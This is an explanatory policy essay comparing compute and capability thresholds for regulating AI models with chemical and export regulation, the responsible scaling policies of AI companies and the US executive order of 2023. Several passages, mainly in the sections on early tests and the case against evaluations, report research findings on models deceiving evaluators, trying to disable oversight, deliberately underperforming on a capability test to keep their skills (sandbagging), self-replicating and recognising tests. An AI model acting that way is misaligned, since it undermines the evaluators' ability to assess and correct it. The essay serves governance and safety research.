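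The first stage was a screening quantity for each chemical of interest. The Department of Homeland Security's *Appendix to Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2007) stresses that exceeding this quantity only required a site to complete an online questionnaire, the Top-Screen, within 60 days, and did not make the site high-risk. The quantity depended on how an attacker might use the chemical. For sulphur dioxide, it was 5,000 pounds if the risk was release as a toxic cloud, and 500 pounds if the risk was theft of transportable containers.

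The department took many of the quantities for toxic and flammable chemicals from the Environmental Protection Agency's rules on accidental releases. It first proposed setting them 25 percent lower because it was concerned with deliberate attacks. It dropped the reduction partly because it was already counting the total amount held at a site, while the agency's rules count each process separately. Those rules are based on the assumption that the worst accident would empty the largest vessel, but the department thought terrorists might attack several vessels at once.

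Officials then used the answers to estimate how vulnerable the site was, what an attack would do and how likely one was. Sites that they did not consider high-risk did not have to write a security plan. Officials provisionally assigned the others to one of four tiers. Those sites had to submit a detailed vulnerability assessment, after which the department confirmed or changed the tier. Each site then wrote a security plan to meet performance standards for areas such as access control, theft and cyber sabotage, which were stricter in the higher tiers. According to GAO, officials had designated about 3,200 (7 percent) of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk as of 2023.

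The Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2007) also has two rules for sites that the first stage failed to sort. If a site did not answer the questionnaire, officials could presume that it was high-risk. This presumption was rebuttable, so it ended if the completed questionnaire showed that the risk was not high. Officials could also demand a questionnaire from a site below every screening quantity, for instance if they had intelligence that terrorists were interested in it.

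A similar power over AI would let a regulator call in a dangerous model that fell below the compute threshold, but officials would first need a reason to look at it. The depot in West, Texas, had never submitted a questionnaire, even though it held far more ammonium nitrate than the screening quantity.

The programme could also improve its second stage without changing the first. *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Tiering Methodology* describes a 2016 revision by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that ran the programme. The new method had better physical models of an attack's effects, better population data and a threat model informed by intelligence. Some sites were classed as high-risk for the first time and others left the programme, partly because the sites themselves had changed. This flexibility left companies with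 some uncertainty. They could look up a screening quantity, but much of the method that determined their tier was sensitive or classified.

Congress let the legal authority for the programme lapse on 28 July 2023. The rules remain in the federal code, but the agency cannot enforce them. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, found that high-risk sites now had to identify and manage their own security risks and could no longer have staff checked against the government's terrorist watchlist.

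### Tonnage that leads to toxicity tests

REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), the EU's main chemicals regulation, has been in force since 2007. It requires companies to register a substance once they manufacture or import a tonne or more of it a year, and the information they must gather increases with the tonnage. Earlier European law required safety tests for chemicals new to the market but let about 100,000 older ones stay on sale without the same tests.

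| Tonnes per company per year | Examples of the tests added at this level |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | Acute toxicity when swallowed, skin allergy, mutations in bacteria |
| 10 or more | 28-day toxicity study, screening for effects on reproduction |
| 100 or more | 90-day toxicity study, effects on development before birth |
| 1,000 or more | Effects on development in a second species, extended study of reproduction |

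The table is a standard list, but companies can sometimes replace a test with existing data or with results for a similar substance. For most of the tests at 100 tonnes and above, they must first send a proposal to the European Chemicals Agency, partly to prevent unnecessary experiments on animals. One result can also make another test necessary. For example, if a substance causes mutations in bacteria, the company may have to investigate whether it does so in animals.

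The results can also change a substance's classification, and with it the tonnage at which Seveso III applies. If the evidence shows that a substance causes cancer, the EU can add it to a list of substances that companies may use only with specific authorisation. The list has no minimum tonnage, although the agency gives priority to substances used in large volumes.

REACH is a closer precedent for compute thresholds than Seveso III, because training compute, like the annual tonnage REACH measures, is not dangerous in itself. REACH uses tonnage as a rough indication of how many people might be exposed, and therefore of how much testing is worth the cost. The tonnes counted under Seveso III are themselves the danger, since a larger tank of chlorine can produce a larger toxic cloud.

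In the United States, a drug can be controlled under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970 whatever the amount, although quantities matter later for production quotas and criminal sentences. A drug's potential for abuse, its accepted medical uses and its likelihood of causing dependence determine which of five schedules it belongs in, and so how tightly the government controls it. The health department evaluates the scientific and medical evidence. Some of that evidence comes from experiments in which experienced recreational drug users take the new drug, a placebo and a known drug of abuse without knowing which is which, and rate how much they like each one. If the department recommends against control, the Attorney General generally cannot control the drug unless a treaty requires it.

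### Would these officials have tested AI models?

Industrial safety law supports Claim A less well than export control does. CoCom's members preferred a formula, but chemical regulators routinely rely on tests, and attach legal duties to whether a fertiliser detonates or a substance causes mutations. REACH also offered a ready model for using compute first and evaluation second. Replacing its annual tonnage with training compute, and its toxicity studies with tests of dangerous abilities, would produce a design close to the one that Heim and Koessler recommended and that the EU AI Act partly follows.

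Someone defending claim A could reply that these tests measure known hazards of a fixed substance. A toxicologist knows what poisoning is before the experiment begins, and chlorine has the same properties at every site. An AI developer, by contrast, may not know which dangerous tasks to test, and a model that fails a task with one set of instructions may succeed with better instructions or more time. The model's abilities can also change after release, when users connect it to new tools or train it further.

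The first half of the reply is only partly right. REACH exists because nobody knew the hazards of many chemicals already in use, although its tests look for familiar kinds of harm such as cancer and birth defects. Process hazard analysis is more open-ended, because a team that asks what would happen if a valve failed may be looking for an accident that has never occurred. Seveso III also counts dangerous substances that an operator can reasonably foresee forming if a process gets out of control, as happened in the accident the directive is named after. A regulator from this tradition might therefore have asked an AI developer for something like a safety report, with a list of plausible disasters and an argument that the safeguards are adequate. That would have gone beyond an input threshold, but it might not have included a direct test of the model.

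Chemical law also allows for change. Operators must revise their analyses when they alter a process, and the law treats unpacked explosives as more dangerous until someone shows that they are not. A regulator could similarly require a new evaluation when a developer gives a model new tools or removes its safeguards. This approach is harder to apply once a developer has published a model's weights, the numerical values needed to run or modify it. A chemical regulator can place duties on whoever holds a dangerous substance because inspectors can visit the tanks and warehouses where it is stored, but thousands of people can copy and modify a published model without the developer or the regulator knowing.

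Finding a test would have been the more serious difficulty for these officials. Homeland Security adopted the environmental agency's toxic and flammable quantities because that agency had already consulted widely and done a thorough analysis. Explosives tests were likewise already available when Seveso III was drafted. Industrial safety law offered a place for a capability test, but no comparable manual existed for AI models, and someone else would have had to write the test. An official in a hurry could easily have set only a compute threshold.

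## Proposals from AI safety researchers for compute and capability thresholds

The AI safety community wrote the first tests meant to find abilities in AI models that could cause a catastrophe, and these tests are the main evidence that evaluation-based triggers came from this community. Heim and Koessler date the first paper on such tests to 2023. But members of the community also proposed compute thresholds that year, and several people endorsed both ideas. Many of them came to see the two triggers as parts of one system, in which compute would determine which models to test.

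### The first tests

Before OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude were widely released in 2023, a small team called ARC Evals tested whether either model could survive and spread on its own. The team was part of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, and later became METR. A model with this ability might copy itself out of its developer's computers, earn money and rent servers to run more copies. In one trial, ARC Evals had GPT-4 write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for odd jobs. The team concluded that neither model could yet spread this way.

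*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) turned this kind of testing into a general proposal. Its 21 authors, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and nonprofits, listed nine dangerous capabilities, including hacking, acquiring weapons, manipulating people and spreading without human help. They wanted developers to test for these capabilities and, separately, for alignment, meaning whether a model tends to use its capabilities harmfully. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or it pursued harmful goals of its own.

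Worrying test results from a smaller model could delay a larger training run, and worrying results during a run could pause it. The developer would test again before release and after any major update. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that in a mature system, a risky training run might need approval from a regulator or outside auditor.

Researchers already measured whether AI models were biased, truthful or abusive. Shevlane and colleagues wanted to extend such tests to harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which very few existing evaluations covered. They acknowledged that regulators of food, drugs, airliners and cars rely on tests of new products.

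### If-then commitments

Under a "responsible scaling policy", a company turns capability tests into triggers by deciding in advance what a given result will require. Anthropic credits the Alignment Research Center with first suggesting such policies. In September 2023, Anthropic became the first major AI company to publish one.

Anthropic modelled its "AI Safety Levels" loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. Laboratory staff can work with harmless microbes at biosafety level 1, but need level 4 containment for viruses such as Ebola. A laboratory can usually look up the right level for a known microbe, but Anthropic had to test each new model to find out how dangerous it was. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic promised to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures fell behind the level the models required.

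Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, popularised the name "if-then commitments" for such policies in 2024. He saw a political advantage in them because people who disagree about whether dangerous AI is coming soon can still agree on what a company should do if it arrives.

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Koessler and colleagues describe the three companies' policies as concentrating on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion and autonomy. Also in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They could define these thresholds by model capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or deployment setting.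 The Seoul text did not list training compute as an option.

The companies still used compute to decide when to test models against these first capability thresholds. They measured "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for improvements in algorithms. If a new model takes twice the training compute of the last one, and better algorithms make each operation twice as productive, its effective compute is four times as high. The first version of Anthropic's policy required new tests at every fourfold increase. OpenAI chose a twofold increase and Google DeepMind a sixfold one.

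### Compute as a way to verify rules

The proposals for compute thresholds drew on arms control. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (March 2023), Shavit asked how governments could check that nobody was secretly training a forbidden model, and used the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons as a precedent. Centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, so inspectors have to check how a country uses them. Similarly, the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one.

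Under Shavit's plan, each specialised AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory. The developer would keep a record of the training run, including the data and settings. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that the recorded training would have produced their snapshots. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a hidden stock.

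Inspectors could use this system to enforce a limit on training compute, rules about training data, or rules about the finished model's test scores. One of Shavit's examples combines a compute threshold with a capability test. A developer that used more than a set amount of compute to teach a model to write code by trial and error would have to stop before the model passed a set score on certain tests. Shavit thought governments should base all such limits on the capabilities that would result, although nobody could yet predict these reliably.

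In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models by capability, as broadly capable models that could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. But they also wanted rules for training, and a developer has to know before a model exists whether such rules apply to it. They therefore suggested, as "one simple approach", a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, an amount of compute they estimated would cost around $100 million or more. A developer who could afford this could probably also afford to comply with the rules.

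They stopped short of recommending that figure. They pointed out that better algorithms would let models below the threshold become more dangerous over time, and that somebody could download a model trained with slightly less compute and train it further. They considered lowering the threshold automatically as models improved on standard benchmarks, or dropping the number and regulating any model likely to outperform the best model already shown to be safe. The US executive order used 10^26 three months later.

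Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had described the same choice to the Senate in May 2023. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Senator Jon Ossoff asked him how a law should define the systems it covered. Altman replied that a compute threshold would be "the easiest" way to decide which models needed a licence, though lawmakers would have to move it as algorithms improved. He preferred capability thresholds, which he said would be harder to define but "more accurate". When pressed for examples, he suggested the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour and the ability to help create new biological agents. Fortune (2025) reported that by May 2025 Altman was warning senators against ill-considered rules that would slow American AI.

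### Compute, capability and risk

Koessler and colleagues add a third kind of threshold, based on risk, and give each of the three a different job.

| Threshold | What it measures | Proposed job | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | Select models for closer scrutiny and precautionary security | Only loosely related to risk |
| Capability | What the model can do | Trigger further safeguards or a pause | Leaves out who might misuse the model and how well society could respond |
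| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | Help to set capability thresholds, and inform major decisions | Estimates are still unreliable |

Risk thresholds are common in other industries. In American aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Aviation engineers have long records of failures, while AI developers have almost none for catastrophic harm, so Koessler and colleagues propose using risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them.

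An invented example shows how a risk threshold could lead to a capability threshold. Let N be the number of groups that try to carry out a biological attack each year, H the deaths from a successful attack, and Δp the amount by which an AI model raises each group's chance of success. The expected number of additional deaths a year is:

N × Δp × H

Suppose that 10 groups try each year, that a successful attack kills 1,000 people, and that a regulator will tolerate at most one additional expected death a year. Then:

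Δp ≤ 1 / (10 × 1,000) = 0.0001

The model must not raise any group's chance of success by more than 0.01 percentage points. No realistic experiment could measure a change that small, so the regulator would instead have to pick an ability that would probably raise the risk too far, such as guiding a novice through the hardest steps of making a weapon, and require developers to test for it.

### From threat to safeguard

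Anthropic (2023) pairs each "Capability Threshold", which determines when its protections need an upgrade, with "Required Safeguards", which set the new standard. For biological weapons, the threat is that a model might let people without expert training do what now takes a specialist. By 2025 the company had set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

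In one test, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high on average as those with only the internet. The groups were small and the test scored only written plans, so the result did not prove that the model had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule out that it had.

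The company therefore released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its third safety level. It added filters to block dangerous conversations about weapons and strengthened its defences against theft of the model's weights.

Deciding whether test results meant the model had crossed the threshold took considerable judgment. No instrument can measure when help becomes "significant" in the way a gauge can measure whether a tank holds 25 tonnes of chlorine. Anthropic wrote the threshold, chose the tests and interpreted the results, and it stood to lose money if it had to delay the model.

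### The case against compute

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, published the best-known academic critique of compute thresholds in 2024. Hooker doubted that training compute tracks risk well and expected any fixed threshold to become obsolete quickly. Heim and Koessler concede much of this. They argue that compute correlates with how well a model predicts its training data, which correlates with useful abilities, which in turn correlate with risk. Because none of these correlations is perfect, they consider compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and would use it only as a first filter.

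Even as a first filter, compute can miss a small but dangerous model. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, cites work by Pan and colleagues in which 11 of 32 AI systems could replicate themselves, and treats this as confirmation that the ability already exists. Copying files to another part of a computer is much easier than earning money and renting servers, so these systems could not necessarily have spread as ARC Evals feared. But one of the 11 used a model with only 14 billion parameters. By the 6ND formula, such a model would need about 120 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, several times more than developers typically used for models of that size, so a compute filter would have missed it.

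Distillation makes this problem worse. A developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers, and the small model acquires some of the larger one's abilities at a fraction of the cost. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released several small models trained on about 800,000 examples, mostly from its much larger R1 model. The version with 32 billion parameters beat o1-mini, which OpenAI had released four months earlier, on several mathematics and coding benchmarks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that better data, new model designs and optimisation can also raise capability without more compute.

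Defenders of compute thresholds reply that it matters most to notice a new danger when it first appears. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that new dangers will probably appear first in the largest models, because the most advanced language models have consistently been those with the most training compute. Regulators could test each new generation and raise the threshold if they found nothing dangerous. Distillation fits this argument fairly well, since the large parent model would usually have been tested first. The argument is weaker once a danger is known. Regulators might learn from the parent model that an ability exists, but they would still have no way to find the dozens of small models that later acquire it.

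Developers can also make a model more capable after its main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning, better prompts and access to tools can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU threshold, could then perform like one trained with:

5 × (5 × 10^24) = 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP

20 × (5 × 10^24) = 10^26 FLOP

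They suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower as a safety margin. They also argue that such improvements help large models at least as much as small ones, so the models with the most training compute should stay ahead.

They expected any weakening of the link between training compute and risk to be gradual. Within months, in September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering to improve its answers. Written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee later explained that progress had until recently come mainly from training compute and data, but that developers could now also improve models with inference compute, the computation a model uses as it answers. Transformer suggests that regulators could also count inference compute and the compute used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Reinforcement learning is easy enough to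 add because the developer does it before release, but inference compute is harder to count because each user can decide how long the model works on a problem.

People who accept compute thresholds disagree about whether to raise or lower them over time. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, but cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, because a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller companies. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run at about $70 million in 2024 and cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the same run would cost about $7 million after seven years. American officials faced a similar problem with limits on computer exports, which they had to raise repeatedly as ordinary computers improved. They could reason that a widely available computer was no longer worth controlling. That reasoning does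 not apply to a model that can help make a weapon, which does not become safer when more people can afford to train it.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities, with no threshold for compute or parameters, because the frontier moves as the technology changes and as people give models different tools and permissions. This definition suits a research report, but a company planning a training run could not use it to tell whether a law applied.

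The main argument for keeping a compute threshold is that it helps decide which models to test. Transformer points out that testing every new model for dangerous abilities would mean thousands of expensive evaluations, most of them on models that obviously pose no danger. Large companies could afford this more easily than start-ups.

### The case against evaluations

Results from capability tests come late. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that developers may not learn what a model can do until after they have released it. By then someone may have stolen the weights, and the company has a strong financial reason to go ahead. Shevlane and colleagues propose testing smaller models first, then testing the large one at intervals during training. This gives some warning, but they acknowledge that some abilities may appear only at a larger scale.

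The result of a capability test also depends on how hard the testers try. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers discovered that it could solve many more problems when prompted to reason step by step, so even an honest test in 2020 would have underestimated it. Small changes in wording can also alter a model's answers considerably. Success at a task shows that a model has the ability, but a model that fails may only have been given the wrong prompt or too little time.

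A regulator could require developers to make a minimum effort when testing a model, such as fine-tuning it for the task and giving it the tools a criminal would have. Shevlane and colleagues recommend both methods for revealing hidden abilities, but warn that the methods and test questions could help people who want a dangerous model. Chemical regulators, by contrast, can publish their detonation test in full because knowing the procedure doesn't help anyone make fertiliser explode.

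A company might also train a model to do badly on a test, or choose tests it expects the model to fail. Shevlane and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen programming its diesel cars to cut emissions only when they detected an official test. Private test questions would make such cheating harder, but the regulator or an outside organisation would have to write them and keep them secret.

Unlike the substances that chemical regulators deal with, an AI model can recognise a test. In 2023 Shevlane and colleagues raised the possibility that a model might behave well during an evaluation and differently afterwards, and by 2025 researchers had shown that this could happen. *ANCHOR* cites Meinke and colleagues for the finding that leading models can strategically deceive evaluators and try to disable oversight. In one of their experiments, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came across a document describing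 the consequences of an arithmetic test it was about to take. The model got about a third of the answers right when the document indicated that a high score would lead to the removal of its arithmetic skills, and almost all of them right when a high score had good consequences.

The researchers had placed the document where the model would find it, so the experiment doesn't show how often models do this unprompted. In a separate 2025 study, Needham and colleagues gave leading models transcripts of AI conversations and asked which came from tests. The models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. Both findings matter for capability thresholds because a high score on a capability test brings restrictions, so a model that has learned this and aims to avoid them has a reason to fail.

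A model could deliberately fail a capability test. Testers can make this harder by fine-tuning the model to perform the task as well as it can, and they can study its internal workings for signs that it is failing on purpose, but neither method gives certainty yet. A compute threshold avoids this problem because a model cannot change the number of operations used to train it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety is not a property of a model on its own, because the danger depends on who uses it and for what. For example, a model can be used to write a persuasive email for marketing or for fraud, and it has no information about which. This objection applies to both compute and capability thresholds. Supporters of capability thresholds accept that context matters, and Koessler and colleagues list the number of malicious users and society's preparedness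 among the factors a capability test leaves out. The objection is strongest for common skills such as writing, and weaker for a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, since few people have a legitimate need for that help and one misuse could kill thousands.

### Company policies after 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks at an acceptable level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's unilateral commitment to pause. Semafor described the earlier rule as a "binary trigger" that Anthropic had replaced with more flexible responses. Firstpost reported that the company blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. One executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral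 commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) begins with recommendations for the whole industry. It also provides for a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports, and an appendix covers commitments that relate to competitors. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026.

OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 has two main levels, "High" for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier and "Critical" for models that could create new ones. It allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

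The companies therefore kept testing for dangerous capabilities, but Anthropic no longer promised to stop unilaterally if the results were bad enough. Voluntary policies always had the weakness that a company could rewrite its own trigger when it became burdensome. Karnofsky had expected governments to take over the commitments eventually, and legislators had begun to do so by the time Anthropic changed course. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

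### What the safety community added

Claim B is well supported on who came first. Before 2023, no government had a test for whether a language model could spread on its own or help a novice make a weapon, and the people who developed these tests worked mainly at safety nonprofits and on AI companies' safety teams. Much of this history, including Heim and Koessler's dating of the first paper, comes from members of the AI safety community, but the publication dates are easy to check.

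There was no clear split between safety researchers favouring tests and others favouring compute thresholds. *Frontier AI Regulation* had 24 authors, seven of whom had also co-written *Model evaluation for extreme risks* two months earlier. The 24 also included Shavit, who designed the system for monitoring chips, and Hooker, who later became a leading critic of compute thresholds.

The author list also includes Kevin Wolf, a lawyer who ran the Commerce Department's export controls under President Obama. The paper doesn't record who suggested 10^26 FLOP, and it states that the listed authors did not necessarily endorse every claim. Wolf's inclusion still suggests that the export control and AI safety communities were already in contact when the compute threshold was being developed. Anderljung and colleagues proposed a number that officials could check in advance, as CoCom's members had wanted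 for computers in 1990.

The safety community also borrowed some of the structure of its capability thresholds from other fields. Anthropic based its levels on laboratory biosafety, while people outside the community looked to other precedents. At the Senate hearing in May 2023, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, called for a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration requires for new drugs. According to Tech Policy Press's transcript, he wanted the review to take place before a company introduced a product to "a hundred million people", a trigger based on the number of users. He also wanted companies to make a case that the benefits outweighed the harms, and outside scientists to examine it. Marcus had no ties to the safety community but also proposed testing before release, although he did not say which abilities the reviewers should test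 for.

Some of the tests would probably have appeared anyway, because governments have their own reasons to ask about hacking and pathogens. An export-control office or a chemical regulator seems much less likely to have proposed ARC Evals' test of whether a model could spread on its own, since those officials worry about what a buyer might do with a computer or how a tank might fail. The question of whether the product itself might escape from its owner came from the AI safety community's long-standing concern with losing control of AI.

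## The US executive order of October 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Pistillo and colleagues call it "the first living example of a compute threshold". An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies and does not need a vote in Congress. The order covered many subjects besides dangerous models. Chilson (2024), a critic who testified at a House oversight hearing, counted 136 reports, guidance documents, proposed regulations and other tasks in it. The order defined dangerous models by their abilities, but used the number of operations in training to determine which developers had to report to the government.

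### Ability in the definition, operations in the threshold

Section 3(k) defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one that learns from broad data, usually without human labels, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works in a wide range of contexts (Federal Register, 2023). It must also perform very well, or be easy to modify to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: helping non-experts to make or use weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically across many targets, and evading human control through deception.

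A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards to stop users from exploiting its dangerous ability. The missile rules similarly disregard operational restrictions, and "dual-use" is also an export-control term. An official trained in export law would have found the definition familiar, though these similarities don't prove that the drafters borrowed from it.

Nobody could apply this definition without testing the model, and the government had no agreed tests. Section 4.2(b) required the Commerce Department to define the "technical conditions" that would make a model or computing cluster subject to the reporting rules. Until it did, the order's own thresholds applied.

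| What the threshold applied to | Threshold | Equivalent in Nvidia H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 operations in training | 10,000 chips for about 33 weeks |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training | 10,000 chips for less than 6 hours |
| A computing cluster in one data centre, with connections above 100 gigabits per second | 10^20 operations per second | About 100,000 chips |

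The equivalents use the H100's 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second and assume that a training run achieves half of it.

These numbers determined which models had to be reported, whatever tests showed about their capabilities. The reporting duty fell on companies developing, or intending to develop, "potential" dual-use foundation models, and Section 4.2(b) applied it to "any model" above the compute threshold. The order would have covered neither the 400-billion-parameter model nor the 10-billion-parameter hacking model in the earlier example. The hacking model might not have met the definition of a dual-use foundation model, which requires "tens of billions" of parameters.

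A separate rule for cloud companies explicitly used compute as a stand-in for ability. According to the full text in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), the order called for American cloud companies to report foreign customers who were training a model with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". Until Commerce worked out how to recognise such a model, officials were to consider any model to have these capabilities if its training took more than 10^26 operations on a cluster above the threshold. The order did not let customers rebut this by showing that the model lacked the capabilities.

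A test could not have replaced the number entirely, because companies also had to report training runs that had not yet begun.

### How high the thresholds were

Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* found no released model above the main threshold. It repeated a rumour that training GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The threshold would cover only the next generation of models, unlike the chip limit, which officials had set just low enough to cover the A100.

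Clark (2024) estimated in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost roughly $100 million, as did Anderljung and colleagues. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought very few American companies had spent that much on one run.

The order set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, for biological models, whose subject matter seemed more dangerous. At the same price per operation, a run of that size costs about $100,000, which a university laboratory could afford. European chemical law also sets lower thresholds for more dangerous substances, but it bases them on hazard tests. Nobody had tested whether biological models became dangerous at 10^23 operations.

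The cluster threshold is a performance parameter, because it measures how fast the machines can run. It is easily confused with the training threshold. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* described 10^26 as a number of operations per second, but it is the total for a training run. A cluster at the reporting threshold, running at its full theoretical speed, would take a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations.

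The order's cluster threshold seems to have been influenced by export controls. It used peak speed, connection speed and location in a single data centre. The chip export rules of October 2022 also used connection speed, and they defined a supercomputer by its peak speed and the space it occupied. The order gives no source for its conditions, so this is an inference from the wording.

### What companies had to report

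A company above the threshold had to tell the government about its current and planned training and how it protected that training from attack. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights and how it kept them secure. It had to describe what it had done to meet safety objectives and supply the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to find a system's flaws, often by behaving like attackers.

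The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for technical standards, had 270 days to write guidelines for these tests. Commerce had only 90 days to start requiring reports. To fill the gap, the order asked for the results of any tests a company had already run on four subjects:

- helping non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- discovering software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them
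- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- self-replication or propagation

The last subject is the strongest sign that the AI safety community influenced the text, since it matches ARC Evals' tests of GPT-4 and Claude and has no obvious precedent in export control or industrial safety.

The test results did not trigger any further duty, however. A company could report that its model was good at designing pathogens and then release it anyway, because Section 4.2 required no pause, licence or particular safeguard. Understanding AI described the order as requiring companies to perform red-team tests, but the text required them to supply results. Until the guidelines existed, this covered only tests that a company had chosen to run.

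The order also started work on government tests that might have supported stronger rules later. The Energy Department was to develop tools to evaluate whether a model's output could pose nuclear, biological or chemical threats, or threats to critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security was to consult AI companies and outside evaluators about the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and then recommend rules, including required safety evaluations. The Commerce Department could have used this work to replace the compute threshold with a trigger based on capability.

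### The Commerce Department's rule

The legal basis for the reports was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president secure supplies for national defence. Trump used it to obtain masks and ventilators in 2020, and Biden used it to increase the production of baby formula. The act also authorises the government to demand information from companies, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence.

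The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, already conducted such studies. On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, it sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning large models. In September 2024 it proposed to make the reporting permanent (Federal Register, 2024). Thea Rozman Kendler, the assistant secretary for export administration, signed the proposal.

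The proposed rule would have worked in stages:

1. Four times a year, a company would email the bureau if it had conducted a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months.
2. The bureau would send questions about training, security, ownership of the weights and red-team results.
3. The company would have 30 days to answer, and seven days to answer any request for clarification.
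4. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop.

The rule still included the definition of a dual-use foundation model, which covered weapons, hacking and the evasion of human control, but the definition did not affect who had to send the initial email. That requirement applied to "any AI model training run" above the threshold. The definition mattered only in the second stage, because most of the bureau's questions would concern dual-use foundation models. The two stages did not amount to a two-stage trigger, because the bureau did not propose to test the model or to impose different duties according to the answers.

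Its officials left the main threshold at 10^26 but changed some technical details. They raised the connection speed for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. They counted fine-tuning as training, which Heim and Koessler would have left out. They also planned a separate survey for biological models.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It acknowledged that 10^26 was higher than the compute used for "all or virtually all models in use". Most early reports would therefore have concerned plans or clusters.

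The bureau justified the rule mainly by the needs of the defence industry. Manufacturers were starting to use AI in aircraft, sensors and cybersecurity software, so the government wanted to know which companies could supply suitable models and how reliable those models were. It also had to prepare for adversaries who might use a model to develop weapons. The bureau relied on this argument to ask about self-replication under a law meant for industrial production, but critics thought the administration had stretched its powers. Chilson objected that the order imposed new regulation "without any Congressional authorization".

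Others criticized the threshold itself. ABC News quoted the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asking what would happen if a model of that size was needed to cure cancer. The order would have required the developer to report such a model, but would not have prevented anyone from training it. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face made the stronger objection that smaller models were becoming more capable and the measure was already growing obsolete. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, agreed that the thresholds did not capture exactly what regulators wanted, but called compute "sort of the best thing we have".

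Better algorithms were also weakening the threshold. At the pace of improvement Pistillo and colleagues cite, a developer in January 2025 would have needed about a third as many operations to match a model trained with 10^26 operations in October 2023.

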